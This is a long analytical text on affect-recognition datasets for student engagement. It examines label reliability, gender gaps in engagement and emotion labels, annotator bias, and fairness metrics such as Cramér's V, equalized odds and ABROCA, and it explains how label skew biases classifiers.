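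CMOSE has an intraclass correlation of 0.84, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.83 to 0.85. This statistic is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between clips:

ICC = σ²_clips / (σ²_clips + σ²_labellers + σ²_error)

The second term in the denominator accounts for some labellers being generally stricter or more lenient than others, and the third accounts for all other variation. This type of ICC is nearly the same as a kappa with squared penalties, so CMOSE's labellers agreed more closely than those of Whitehill and colleagues, who found a kappa of 0.68 for clips of similar length.

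The CMOSE labellers worked from a shared list, however, and people using the same list tend to agree even when the list is wrong. If it treats looking down as a sign of disengagement, all seven labellers will mark down a student who is taking notes, and the ICC will be high. Whitehill and colleagues found that in still frames, a student looking at the bottom of the iPad was hard to distinguish from one looking at their lap, which counted as disengagement. Such frames were rare and the video usually resolved the ambiguity, but labellers who saw only the frame could agree on the wrong label. Labellers who share an expectation about women's or men's faces could likewise agree and still misjudge one gender.

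Raters sometimes disagree because a clip is ambiguous rather than because one of them is wrong, and reducing their ratings to one label hides this. Aung and Whitehill (2018) trained classifiers on the full distribution of ratings, for example 10 per cent for each of the two lowest levels, 50 per cent for the third and 30 per cent for the highest. On 10,698 faces of 20 people, these classifiers fitted the data significantly better than those trained on single labels.

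### Checks on the labels

*Revisiting Annotations in Online Student Engagement* (2024) describes how researchers checked DAiSEE's labels by having better-prepared people relabel more than 7,000 clips. The relabelling followed the Human Expert Labeling Process (HELP), which uses labellers with a background in psychology or education. The labellers rate behaviour (is the student on task?) and feeling (is the student motivated, bored or confused?) separately, and a fixed rule combines the ratings into "engaged" or "not engaged". For example, a student who is on task and highly motivated counts as engaged. According to *OPEN*, the labellers also mark where a student's state changes, instead of giving one label to a clip of fixed length.

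The relabelling exposed inconsistencies in DAiSEE's original labels but did not remove the skew. The researchers tested three kinds of classifier and concluded that imbalance was the main obstacle with both the old and new labels. The persistence of the skew is the best available evidence that the rarity of disengagement in DAiSEE is not due only to careless crowd workers or the four-level scale. It doesn't show whether the students were engaged or just behaving well for the camera, because an expert would see an attentive face in both cases.

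Labellers using the HELP protocol also disagree. Aslan, Okur and colleagues, in *Human Expert Labeling Process*, tested a version of it on recordings of an after-school maths course at a Turkish high school. Six labellers trained for about eight hours and could see both the student and the student's screen. Across 104 hours of recordings, their agreement on whether a student's feelings were positive or negative was 0.55 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for several labellers and missing ratings. Their agreement on whether the student was calm or activated was 0.61. In earlier trials, labellers always agreed more when choosing between two options than among three. Anyone relabelling DAiSEE has less information than these labellers had, because its clips don't include the student's screen and are already cut to ten seconds.

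*Mapping Bias* (Vedantham, Chouti and colleagues, 2025) checked DAiSEE's labels with software instead of people. The researchers ran two neural networks on 100 images labelled as engagement and 100 labelled as boredom. The networks estimate valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is), each from −1 to 1. The researchers expected engaged faces to show positive valence and moderate arousal, and bored faces to be low on both. The engaged faces had a neutral average valence on one network (−0.015) and a clearly negative one on the other (−0.415). The researchers conclude that the engagement labels contain substantial noise and that the boredom labels are more reliable.

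This conclusion is weak, partly because the reported averages do not fit it well. Both networks give bored faces a higher valence than engaged ones, by about 0.09 on the first and 0.42 on the second. The second network's boredom figures for valence, arousal and spread are also exactly one eleventh of the first's, which suggests a mistake in the table. More importantly, the check assumes that engaged people look pleased. Somebody concentrating hard may frown or show no expression, and DAiSEE's labellers were rating engagement rather than enjoyment.

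Test scores provide another check on the labels. Whitehill and colleagues found that students who looked "very engaged" for more of the session did better on the test afterwards, with a correlation of 0.47 across 21 students. But these students had also done better on the test beforehand (0.57), and the researchers found no significant link between apparent engagement and improvement. The labels may partly reflect how good students already were at the game. However, the researchers suspect that the strongest students had little room to improve, and 21 students are too few to settle the question.

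### Observers' labels and students' own reports

Students know things about their own engagement that an observer cannot see, and Khan and colleagues mention an argument that self-report is the most valid way to measure its emotional and cognitive parts. But asking students during the lesson interrupts them, and asking afterwards relies on their memory. Whitehill and colleagues add that some students think it is cool to say they are bored, while others are embarrassed to admit it. Students may also mean different things by "engaged".

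Self-report datasets differ mainly in when students were asked for their ratings. Leng and colleagues collected 699 ratings during lessons, each matched to the sensor recordings just before it. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* uses two datasets, PAFE and DREAMS, in which students answered a prompt every 40 seconds. For DIPSER, Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues had students rate their attention and emotions while going through a recording of the previous day's session. Students had to repeat the labelling until they had marked at least three changes of attention or emotion for each activity. A student whose attention and emotions stayed steady would have had to invent changes, so DIPSER's self-reports may contain more changes than the students experienced.

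Comparing students' labels directly with observers' labels requires both for the same moments. DIPSER has four expert ratings for each student as well as the student's own. The University of Edinburgh's *PUZZLED Watching Students Watching Educational Videos Dataset* has ten videos, each about ten minutes long, which the student and three researchers labelled second by second. Its sample of ten volunteers can show how a student's labels and an observer's differ, but is too small to show how often they differ among students in general.

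Comparing students' reports with their appearance is only useful if researchers keep the cases in which the two conflict. For PAFE, experts reviewed the students' answers and removed mismatches in which a student seemed drowsy. This gives a classifier cleaner training examples, but it also makes students' reports and appearance seem to match more closely than they do.

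## Why are women and men labelled differently?

Thiering and colleagues split DAiSEE's engagement labels by gender and found that the most common label is "very high" for women and "high" for men. In the physics game that Bosch and colleagues studied, by contrast, observers recorded engagement less often for girls than for boys, and frustration more than twice as often.

| State recorded in the physics game | Girls | Boys |
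|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 72.4% | 85.7% |
| Frustration | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Boredom | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Confusion | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Delight | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Off task (recorded separately) | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Thiering and colleagues measure the gender gap in DAiSEE's labels by correlating the women's distribution over the four levels with the men's, which gives 0.82. The measure is awkward because it uses only four pairs of numbers, two of them close to zero. If about 6 per cent of each gender's clips are in the bottom two levels, as in the dataset as a whole, a correlation of 0.82 would mean that roughly 58 per cent of the women's clips and 39 per cent of the men's are labelled "very high".

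The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the labels mean different things. Observers of the physics game had to choose one state at a time, so a girl who was working hard and getting frustrated counted as frustrated, not engaged. The girls' extra frustration (10.1 percentage points) makes up three-quarters of their shortfall in engagement (13.3 points). DAiSEE's labellers rated engagement and frustration separately, so they could have given the same girl "very high" for both.

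The two remaining gaps could have several causes. Women and men may really behave differently, or a particular task may suit one gender better. Labellers may read the same expression differently on a woman's face than on a man's. Or the gaps may be due to chance in who took part.

### Could it be chance?

Bosch and colleagues had 1,767 observations of 137 pupils, about 13 each. DAiSEE has far more clips per person. The formula for repeated observations of the same people gives a rough test of whether chance could explain the gaps. It uses ρ, the correlation between observations of the same person. If ρ is 0.3, both gaps are a little over three standard errors wide. A standard error is the typical size of a chance error, and statisticians usually look for a gap of at least two. If ρ is 1, both gaps are just under two standard errors wide.

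Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain either gap, but a few people could account for much of the gap in DAiSEE. Each of the 32 women supplies about 3 per cent of the women's clips. If six women were labelled "very high" in every clip, replacing them with six who never received that label would remove the whole gap. Thiering and colleagues report neither a significance test nor a breakdown by person, but anyone with the dataset could produce both.

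### Real differences and differences tied to the task

Lam, Jimerson and colleagues (2012), in *Do girls and boys perceive themselves as equally engaged in school?*, surveyed 3,420 students in grades 7 to 9 in twelve countries and found that girls reported more engagement than boys, which agrees with DAiSEE. Bosch's pupils were in grades 8 and 9 in one of the same countries, but there the girls were less engaged than the boys. A girl who likes school may still dislike a particular game, and a questionnaire about school in general covers months of lessons, while an observer in Bosch's physics class watched a pupil for 20 seconds at most.

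Researchers also disagree about what causes the general difference. According to Brookings' *Boys enjoy educational advantages despite being less engaged in school than girls*, some blame the bias of mostly middle-class, female teachers, and others point to how families bring up girls. Lam's figures come from students themselves, so teachers' bias can't directly explain them. Girls who have learned to be good pupils may also be more willing to describe themselves that way.

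Women's faces may be slightly more expressive. *Demographic effects on facial emotion expression* reports that women pull up the corners of their lips more strongly than men, by 0.165 standard deviations. It found no significant gender difference in raised cheeks, the other movement in a happy expression. Given the difference in lip movement, a randomly chosen woman would have a bigger smile than a randomly chosen man about 55 per cent of the time. Even if labellers judged engagement entirely by smiles, a gap of 58 to 39 per cent would require a difference in smiling about three times as large.

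An explanation based on the task fits the physics data better. Pupils had to draw ramps, levers, pendulums and springboards with a mouse to steer a ball to a balloon, and could get stuck, whereas someone watching a recorded lecture has no task to fail. The girls had higher rates of frustration, confusion, boredom and off-task behaviour and a lower rate of delight, as one would expect if the game suited the boys better. However, the delight figures come from only about twenty observations of each gender. Bosch and colleagues warn that the mix of states depends on the software students use.

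We can only guess why the game might have suited boys. They may have played more games like it or known more physics. The pupils took a physics test before playing, so comparing girls and boys with similar scores would begin to test the second explanation. Alternatively, the classroom may have mattered more than the game, if girls showed frustration more openly than boys in front of classmates and observers. The observers would then have recorded a real difference in expression but not necessarily in feeling.

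### Do labellers read the same face differently?

The largest test of labellers' bias comes from facial expression recognition. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, used OpenFace to detect the two movements that define a happy expression, raised cheeks and raised lip corners. They count labels as unbiased if

P("happy" | movements, woman) = P("happy" | movements, man)

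so that gender makes no difference once the movements are the same. Photographs from the web failed this test. Among faces showing both movements, 86 per cent of the women and 78 per cent of the men had the label "happy" in AffectNet, a very large collection. In RAF-DB, a smaller one, the figures were 91 and 81 per cent. Labellers also called men "angry" more often than women with the same movements. Two sets of laboratory portraits showed no significant gap.

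Chen and Joo conclude that the labellers of the web photographs were biased, because OpenFace was about equally accurate for women and men. This doesn't quite follow, because when software makes random errors, the women and men it flags as smiling can still differ in how often they are really smiling. If 36 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men in a collection are smiling, and the software is right 88 per cent of the time for both, it will flag 39 per cent of the women and 27 per cent of the men. These shares are close to those implied by Chen and Joo's figures for AffectNet. But only 80 per cent of the flagged women and 65 per cent of the flagged men will really be smiling, so even labellers who made no mistakes would seem biased towards calling women happy. In AffectNet, labellers called 78 per cent of the women and 70 per cent of the men with raised lip corners happy. That gap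 of 8 percentage points is smaller than the 15-point gap in the example, which involves no bias.

The example probably exaggerates, because the software is likely to make its mistakes on faint smiles, which labellers are also unsure about. Chen and Joo also found that gender still predicted the label when they used the strength of each movement instead of its presence, although that measurement contains errors too. The laboratory portraits don't settle the matter, because the people in them posed a fixed list of expressions. Women and men therefore smiled about equally often, and the gap would shrink with or without biased labellers. These sets are also small, at 980 and 1,207 photographs.

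Experiments can test this by putting identical expressions on male and female faces. Hama and Koeda (2023), in *Characteristics of healthy Japanese young adults*, animated 306 expressions on two male and two female faces and showed all 1,224 clips to thirty students. The students judged happiness and surprise to be more intense on the female faces. They recognised anger more accurately on the male faces, and happiness, sadness, disgust and surprise more accurately on the female ones. The effects were small, and with only two faces of each gender, some may be due to those particular faces rather than to gender.

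Face shape seems to be part of the cause. According to *Do We Expect Women to Look Happier Than They Are?* (Steephen, Mehta and Bapi, 2018), feminine features strengthen the cues of happiness, so a woman looks happier than a man with the same smile. *Facial appearance, gender, and emotion expression* (2004) reports two studies that matched men's and women's faces on features suggesting dominance or friendliness. People then rated the women as angrier and the men as happier, reversing the stereotype.

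Beliefs about a person also affect which emotions people see in their face. In *Is Emotion Perception Altered by Gaze Direction, Gender Appearance, and Gender Identity*, van der Wel, Prodanova and colleagues (2024) showed 74 people photographs of men and women described as cisgender or transgender. Participants saw the male faces as angrier and less fearful when the description was "transgender", and the female faces as less angry and more fearful. Face shape can't explain this, because the photographs were the same.

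Such effects don't appear in every group of observers. Reardon, Earp and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Student Assessment of Pediatric Patient Pain*, showed 499 medical students a video of a five-year-old having blood taken, and told half that the child was a boy and half that it was a girl. The average pain ratings were 48.7 and 46.9 out of 100, not a significant difference. In two earlier studies with the same video, other adults had rated the "boy" as being in more pain. The students' medical training may have made them fairer, or the sample, which fell short of the planned 550, may have been too small to detect the effect.

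None of these experiments asked people to rate engagement. If labellers take a pleasant face as a sign of interest, seeing women as happier would raise women's engagement labels, as in DAiSEE. But seeing men as angrier should make boys look more frustrated, and the observers of the physics game recorded more frustration in girls. Bias could still explain their result if they had a different prejudice, such as expecting girls to struggle with physics. They judged pupils partly by their progress in the game, and someone who expects a girl to struggle may see a pause as a sign of difficulty.

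### What could separate the explanations

A short formula makes clear why the labels alone can't separate real differences from labellers' bias. The share of a gender's clips that gets a given label is

P(label | gender) = Σ P(label | state, gender) × P(state | gender)

where the sum runs over the states that a student may be in. The first factor on the right describes the labellers and the second describes the students, but the dataset contains only their combined result. Perhaps 58 per cent of the women's clips and 39 per cent of the men's really show very high engagement, and the labellers were faultless. Or perhaps the true figure is 48 per cent for both, and labellers moved 10 in every 100 women's clips up and 9 in every 100 men's clips down. Both accounts produce the same labels, and more clips labelled in the same way would only make the two percentages more precise.

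Thiering and colleagues also think it may be impossible to tell the two apart. They infer that an ideal classifier would give every group the same distribution of predictions, but this is right only if the groups don't really differ. If the girls in the physics class were more frustrated than the boys, a teacher relying on a classifier that predicted equal frustration would miss some of the girls' frustration.

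The most direct test of the labellers would be to transfer the movements in DAiSEE's clips to male and female faces and give each version to a random half of the labellers. If the same movements got higher ratings on a woman's face, the difference would come from the labellers. If ratings followed the original student's gender, it would come from the students' behaviour. Researchers could run a similar test on the language models that some developers now use as raters. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) changes the gender in an image's caption and checks whether the model's emotion labels, which include engagement, stay the same.

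Labels can be checked against self-reports. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) uses 1,001 short descriptions of events by writers whose gender and intended emotion were known. Labellers who saw only the text chose the wrong emotion 27.8 per cent of the time for men and 23.6 per cent for women. In *Adult judgments of children's pain and fear during venipuncture*, adults' ratings matched boys' own pain ratings 35 per cent of the time and girls' 25.5 per cent. The adults both overestimated and underestimated girls' pain more often than boys'. Overestimates and underestimates can partly cancel out, so labellers could be much worse at reading one gender without giving it a noticeably higher or lower average. But women and men may also differ in how readily they admit to being bored, which would create a gender gap in the self-reports themselves.

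Learning outcomes avoid that problem if they come from tests, but looking engaged may have little to do with learning. NAAEE's *Correlating observed and self reported student engagement* studied sixth graders in lessons at an environmental education centre. Students' ratings of their own engagement correlated with the gains they reported, but observers' ratings did not. Since students reported both their engagement and their gains, an optimistic student would score high on both. Still, if observers' ratings barely predict learning for anyone, test scores won't show whose labels are wrong.

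To find out how much of the difference between women's and men's labels depends on the task, researchers would need the same students to watch a lecture and play the game, and the same labellers to rate both. The two datasets also differ in the students' age and country, the room, and whether the observers were present.

A gender pattern learned from one dataset may be reversed in another setting. A classifier that learned from DAiSEE to score women higher would tend to overrate the girls in the physics class, so their teacher would get fewer warnings about the pupils whom observers most often saw frustrated. A classifier trained on the physics class could underrate women watching a lecture. Merging the two datasets might not remove these patterns, since a network could learn to raise women's scores in front of a webcam at home and lower them in a school computer room.

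## How are skew and unequal performance measured?

Demographic skew and group-label skew need separate measures, because a dataset can have one without the other. Measuring whether a classifier performs equally well across groups is harder, because researchers disagree about what equal performance means, and some of their definitions can't be met at the same time.

### Measures of the data

For demographic skew, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, recommend a measure that ecologists use for the diversity of species, the effective number of groups:

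effective number = exp(−Σ p_g ln p_g)

Here p_g is the share of the dataset that belongs to group g, and the sum runs over the groups. The quantity in brackets is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the group of a randomly drawn person is. The effective number is 1 if everyone belongs to one group, and it equals the number of groups if all groups are the same size. It falls slowly at first as the groups become unequal. DAiSEE, with 80 men and 32 women, has an effective number of 1.82 out of 2, and a dataset that was 90 per cent male would still have one of 1.38.

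For group-label skew, the same review recommends Cramér's V. Its starting point is the number of images that each combination of group and label would have if the mix of labels were the same in every group. The calculation compares these expected counts with the real ones:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

V = √( (χ² / n) / min(G − 1, L − 1) )

where n is the number of images, G the number of groups and L the number of labels. V is 0 if every group has the same mix of labels. With two genders, it is 1 only if each label belongs entirely to women or entirely to men.

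AffectNet, a large collection of web photographs, shows why both measures are necessary. Its developers did not record gender, so Dominguez-Catena and colleagues estimated it with FairFace and published the counts in 2025. Women make up 50.5 per cent of the 282,853 training images, and the effective number of genders is 2.00, which is perfect balance to two decimal places. But women are only 28 per cent of the "angry" faces (6,962 of 24,765, where an even spread would give about 12,500) and 60 per cent of the "happy" ones (79,797 of 134,038). Over all seven labels V is 0.19, and "angry" and "happy" account for 87 per cent of the χ². *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (Dominguez-Catena et al., 2022) reports the same pattern in another web collection, FER+, where women are 50.1 per cent of all faces but 36 per cent of the angry ones.

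FairFace's mistakes probably make V too low. If it got the gender of 8 per cent of faces wrong, regardless of expression, the true V would be about 0.23.

The same formulas apply to the published figures for other groupings and datasets. The table uses the earlier estimate that, in DAiSEE, 58 per cent of the women's clips and 39 per cent of the men's have the top engagement label. The figures for the physics game are based on the assumption that girls and boys were observed equally often.

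| Dataset and grouping | Groups | Effective number | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet, gender | 2 | 2.00 | 0.19 |
| AffectNet, ethnicity | 7 | 3.15 | 0.04 |
| DAiSEE, gender | 2 | 1.82 | about 0.18 |
| Physics game, gender | 2 | 1.97 | about 0.18 |

AffectNet shows the opposite pattern for ethnicity. FairFace classified 68 per cent of the dataset's faces as white, but the mix of expressions hardly differs between ethnic groups. Part of the contrast with gender comes from the formula, which divides by 6 for ethnicity and by 1 for gender. Without that division, the figure for ethnicity would be 0.10, which is still half the figure for gender.

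DAiSEE and the physics game have almost the same V, although women got the higher engagement labels in one and the lower labels in the other. V measures the strength of an association but not its direction, so a developer can't tell from V that two datasets will bias a classifier in opposite directions. Ducher's Z, a local measure, gives the direction for each combination of group and label. It ranges from −1, when the combination never occurs, to 1, when it occurs as often as the totals allow. In AffectNet, Z is −0.44 for angry women and 0.18 for happy women.

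When there are two groups, the review treats a V below 0.1 as weak and one between 0.1 and 0.3 as medium. It found no strong association in any of twenty facial expression datasets. Web collections generally had more gender skew by label than laboratory ones, where each person usually poses every expression. The review's thresholds don't account for sample size. If DAiSEE's clips are equivalent to about 360 independent ones, as estimated earlier, V would typically be about 0.09 by chance if gender were unrelated to the labels.

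Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025) argue in *Faces of Fairness* that diversity measures from ecology have little to do with how a classifier learns. They prefer measures of how strongly the label depends on a person's group. Their criticism of the effective number is fair, but Cramér's V already measures this dependence, though more crudely.

### Does each group get the same predictions?

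Several criteria for classifiers are easiest to state for a program that either flags a clip as disengaged or doesn't. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the program flags the clip, Y = 1 that observers labelled it disengaged, and A the student's group. Demographic parity requires the program to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men)

A perfect classifier fails the demographic parity test whenever the groups' base rates differ. Suppose a course has 100 women, of whom 10 are disengaged, and 100 men, of whom 30 are. A perfect classifier flags 10 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men. To flag 20 per cent of each group, it would have to wrongly flag at least 10 engaged women and miss at least 10 disengaged men.

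| Invented example | Perfect classifier | Classifier forced to flag 20 per cent of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged women found | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Attentive women flagged | 0 of 90 | 10 of 90 |
| Disengaged men found | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Attentive men flagged | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Error rate, women and men | 0% and 0% | 10% and 10% |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) make this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and add another. A program could satisfy parity by selecting the same percentage of each group, even if it chose accurately in one group and almost at random in the other, perhaps because it had little training data for the second.

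One advantage of demographic parity for engagement data is that it doesn't use the labels. If observers overrate women's engagement, a classifier that copies their ratings perfectly will pass every test based on those labels but fail demographic parity. An accurate classifier will also fail if the women really are more engaged, so a parity gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bias.

With several engagement levels, researchers can compare how often each group receives each level. Thiering and colleagues summarised this comparison for a DAiSEE classifier with a correlation. The classifier never predicted the bottom two levels. It rated 77 per cent of men's clips "high" and 23 per cent "very high", against 57 and 43 per cent of women's clips. These shares differ by 20 percentage points at each of the top two levels, and women's clips get the highest rating nearly twice as often as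 men's. Yet across all four levels, the correlation between the men's and women's shares is 0.90, which looks like close agreement.

The correlation is high largely because both lists begin with two zeros. Correlation also ignores scale. If a program spread men over the four levels as (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) and women as (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), the correlation would be exactly 1, even though 40 per cent of the men and none of the women would be in the bottom two levels. A better summary is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two genders' shares at each level. For Thiering's classifier it is 0.20, meaning that a fifth of one gender's predictions would have to change to match the other's distribution.

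### Does each group get the same errors?

Hardt and his co-authors proposed two criteria that do use the labels. Equal opportunity requires the program to find the same share of the disengaged clips in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = men)

Equal opportunity is meant for outcomes that people want, such as a loan for someone who would repay it. On a teacher's dashboard, the equivalent is help for a student who has lost focus. The criterion requires the program to flag clips of unfocused students at the same rate in every group. Equalized odds also requires equal false alarm rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A), the share of attentive clips that the program flags by mistake. A perfect classifier meets both criteria, even when base rates differ between groups.

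As a formula, worst-group error is

max over groups a of P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a)

The error rate can be used unchanged with several levels of engagement, but it combines different kinds of error. In the table above, the forced classifier has an error rate of 10 per cent for both women and men. The errors for women are all false alarms, while the errors for men are all missed cases, in which the teacher isn't alerted to the student.

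A classifier that labels everyone engaged can do well on all of these criteria, even though it never detects disengagement. If 5 per cent of each gender's clips are disengaged, it satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly, with a worst-group error of 5 per cent. Fairness figures for datasets like DAiSEE therefore mean little unless the researcher also reports how many of the disengaged clips the classifier finds.

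To extend equal opportunity to several labels and several groups, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, in their 2025 work, take the largest gap between any two groups for each label and average over the L labels:

(1/L) Σ_y max over a, b of |P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = a) − P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = b)|

Their strictest version of equalized odds does the same for every pairing of true and predicted label, so it also compares how often the classifier mistakes "high" for "low" in each group. Unlike the usual definition, their version of demographic parity first rescales the results so that every true label counts equally within each group. A perfect classifier then scores 0 even when base rates differ between groups, so a low score doesn't show that the groups get similar predictions.

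Averaging the gap over labels is a problem when some labels are very rare. Thiering's classifier found none of the clips at the bottom two levels for either gender, so those levels would contribute two gaps of zero and halve the average. A rare label can also inflate the average. DAiSEE's test set has four "very low" clips. If three were of men and one of a woman, and a classifier got only the woman's right, the gap at that level would be 1, and that single clip would add 0.25 to the average.

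These formulas also treat engagement levels as unordered, so mistaking "very low" for "very high" counts the same as mistaking "high" for "very high". Researchers could add each group's average signed error (predicted level minus labelled level), which would show whether the program overrates or underrates that group.

### ABROCA

All the criteria above depend on a particular choice of cut-off, and a school may change the cut-off later. ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, covers the whole range. An ROC curve plots the share of disengaged clips that a program finds against the share of attentive clips that it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the area under this curve. ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves:

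ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_women(t) − ROC_men(t)| dt

where t is the false alarm rate. It is 0 if the curves coincide, and it can't exceed 0.5 if the program does at least as well as guessing for both groups. Unlike the difference between two AUCs, it still registers a gap when the curves cross, with the program better for women at strict cut-offs and better for men at lenient ones. With four engagement levels, researchers have to merge them into two or calculate ABROCA for each level against the rest.

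Acosta, Henderson and colleagues, in *What's Fair is Fair*, used ABROCA to compare how well models predicted girls' and boys' attention in a museum from their faces and posture. They had usable data from 65 pupils, and a sample that small can produce a considerable ABROCA by chance alone. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two groups for whom a classifier was equally good, with an AUC of 0.8, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. Random variation in the ROC curves can only add to the area between them, because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference. The inflation was worse when one group or one label was much rarer than the other, as is normal in engagement data.

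Unlike the simulated cases, clips from the same person are not independent, so a test set of 2,000 clips from 20 people could have a chance level closer to that of the smallest simulations. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) introduces a significance test for ABROCA. For video data, such a test would need to resample whole people rather than clips.

ABROCA compares groups at the same false alarm rate, while a school applies the same cut-off score to every group. Like the AUC, it therefore can't detect a program that ranks clips perfectly within each gender but scores all the men higher. Both ROC curves would be perfect, so ABROCA would be 0.

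### Why the criteria conflict

Teachers might also want a flag to mean the same thing for every student. This requires equal precision (the share of flags that are right), also called positive predictive value (PPV), in each group. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published in 2017, shows that precision is tied to the error rates by

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

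where p is the group's base rate, FPR its false alarm rate and FNR the share of disengaged clips that the program misses. The formula follows from counting. The disengaged clips that the program finds make up a share p(1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the false alarms that go with them, and dividing by 1 − p turns these into a rate among attentive clips.

In the earlier example of a course with 10 disengaged women and 30 disengaged men, a classifier might find 60 per cent of the disengaged students in each group and be right in 60 per cent of its flags for each. Among the men, it would find 18 and wrongly flag 12 of the 70 who are attentive, or 17 per cent. Among the women, it would find 6 and wrongly flag 4 of the 90 who are attentive, or 4 per cent. An attentive man would be about four times as likely as an attentive woman to be wrongly flagged. A developer could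 tune the classifier to a false alarm rate of 10 per cent for both groups, but then 72 per cent of the men's flags would be right, compared with 40 per cent of the women's.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores. A score is calibrated if, in every group, 30 per cent of the clips that score 0.3 are disengaged, and likewise for every other value. The average score in a group then equals its base rate p. If disengaged clips score x on average and the others score y, it follows that px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

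y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

Treating both groups equally in terms of errors requires x and y to be the same for both. The left side is then the same for both, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. Kleinberg et al. also showed that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

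A simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable flags. It used a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. With a cut-off of 0.5 for both, the false alarm rate was 26.7 per cent in the first group and 9.3 per cent in the second, and the program missed 28.2 and 52.6 per cent of positive cases, respectively. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.3 almost equalised both error rates, but only about 54 per cent of that group's flags were then correct, against 73 per cent in the first.

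The theorem applies to engagement software wherever label rates differ by group. In the physics game, observers recorded frustration in 17.5 per cent of observations of girls and 7.4 per cent of observations of boys. If a program found 60 per cent of these cases in each group, and 60 per cent of its flags in each group were correct, it would wrongly flag 8.5 per cent of the girls' observations without frustration and 3.2 per cent of the boys'.

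### Which criterion suits a teacher's dashboard?

When a dashboard flags a student as inattentive, the teacher usually looks at the student or asks a question. This does little harm if the flag was wrong, but a student whom the program misses may get no help. *Fair Enough* (2021) makes the same argument about predicting grades, where wrongly rating a struggling student as good is the worse mistake. It favours equal opportunity, a measure that considers only the students who need attention.

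False alarms also do harm. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied software that predicts which college students will fail to finish. They point out that wrongly flagged students take up advisers' limited time and carry the stigma of being singled out. They found that adjusting such a program's output could improve fairness metrics while some groups' errors stayed as bad or got worse, so they recommend looking at who appears on an adviser's list and who doesn't. Concern about both false alarms and missed cases is a reason to use equalized odds, which *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) prefers to demographic parity, calibration and predictive parity.

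*Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) notes that equalising errors across groups typically requires a different cut-off for each group, so the dashboard would need to know every student's gender or ethnicity, or guess it from the face. Teachers may also learn to ignore flags for a group if those flags are often wrong. But equal precision alone doesn't ensure that a program finds disengaged students equally well in each group. It can be right in 60 per cent of its flags for both genders while finding most of the disengaged men and hardly any of the disengaged women.

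*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) raises a deeper objection to equal error rates, which is that they depend on who else is in the group as well as on how the program treats each person. In the invented course, 12 of 70 attentive men get a false alarm. If 70 more men enrolled who were so plainly attentive that the program never flagged them, the rate would halve to 12 in 140, though nothing would have changed for the original men. A gap in false alarm rates can therefore come from one group having more borderline cases, which makes it weaker evidence of unfair treatment. The share of disengaged students found has the same weakness, because it is higher when a group's disengaged students are asleep at their desks than when they are quietly daydreaming.

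For a dashboard that only prompts a teacher to check, equal opportunity still seems the best main criterion, with precision reported for each group so that teachers know how far to trust a flag. If a flag went on a student's record or affected a grade, false alarms would matter at least as much as misses. In either case, each group needs enough clips for reliable estimates. If the program finds 6 of 10 disengaged clips of women, the standard error of its recall is about 15 percentage points, even if all ten clips show different women.

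Equal opportunity also takes the observers' labels as the truth. If observers mark a bored woman as engaged because she is smiling, she is no longer among the students the program is supposed to find, so missing her doesn't count as an error. Hardt and his co-authors proved that every criterion that uses only the labels, the predictions and the groups has a related limit, because situations that call for different judgements about fairness can produce identical figures.

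## How does a skewed dataset produce a skewed classifier?

During training, a classifier learns how often each label goes with each kind of picture, and it falls back on those frequencies when a picture is hard to read. If the frequencies are skewed, its guesses about unclear pictures will be skewed too. Most of this follows from simple arithmetic, and researchers have tested parts of it by skewing collections of face photographs.

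### Why rare labels lose

Suppose that 100 training clips look the same to a network. In each, the student gazes past the screen with a blank expression. Observers labelled 24 of them disengaged and 76 engaged. The network has to give all 100 the same probability of disengagement, q, so its average cross-entropy penalty is

−0.24 ln q − 0.76 ln(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 0.24. Training therefore moves the output towards the share of similar clips that have the label. If the program reports the more probable label, it calls all 100 students engaged and makes 24 mistakes. Calling them all disengaged would mean 76 mistakes. By the standard of average error the program has done as well as it can, but it has found none of the disengaged students.

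Bayes' rule explains where a figure like 24 per cent comes from. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the clip = odds before × likelihood ratio

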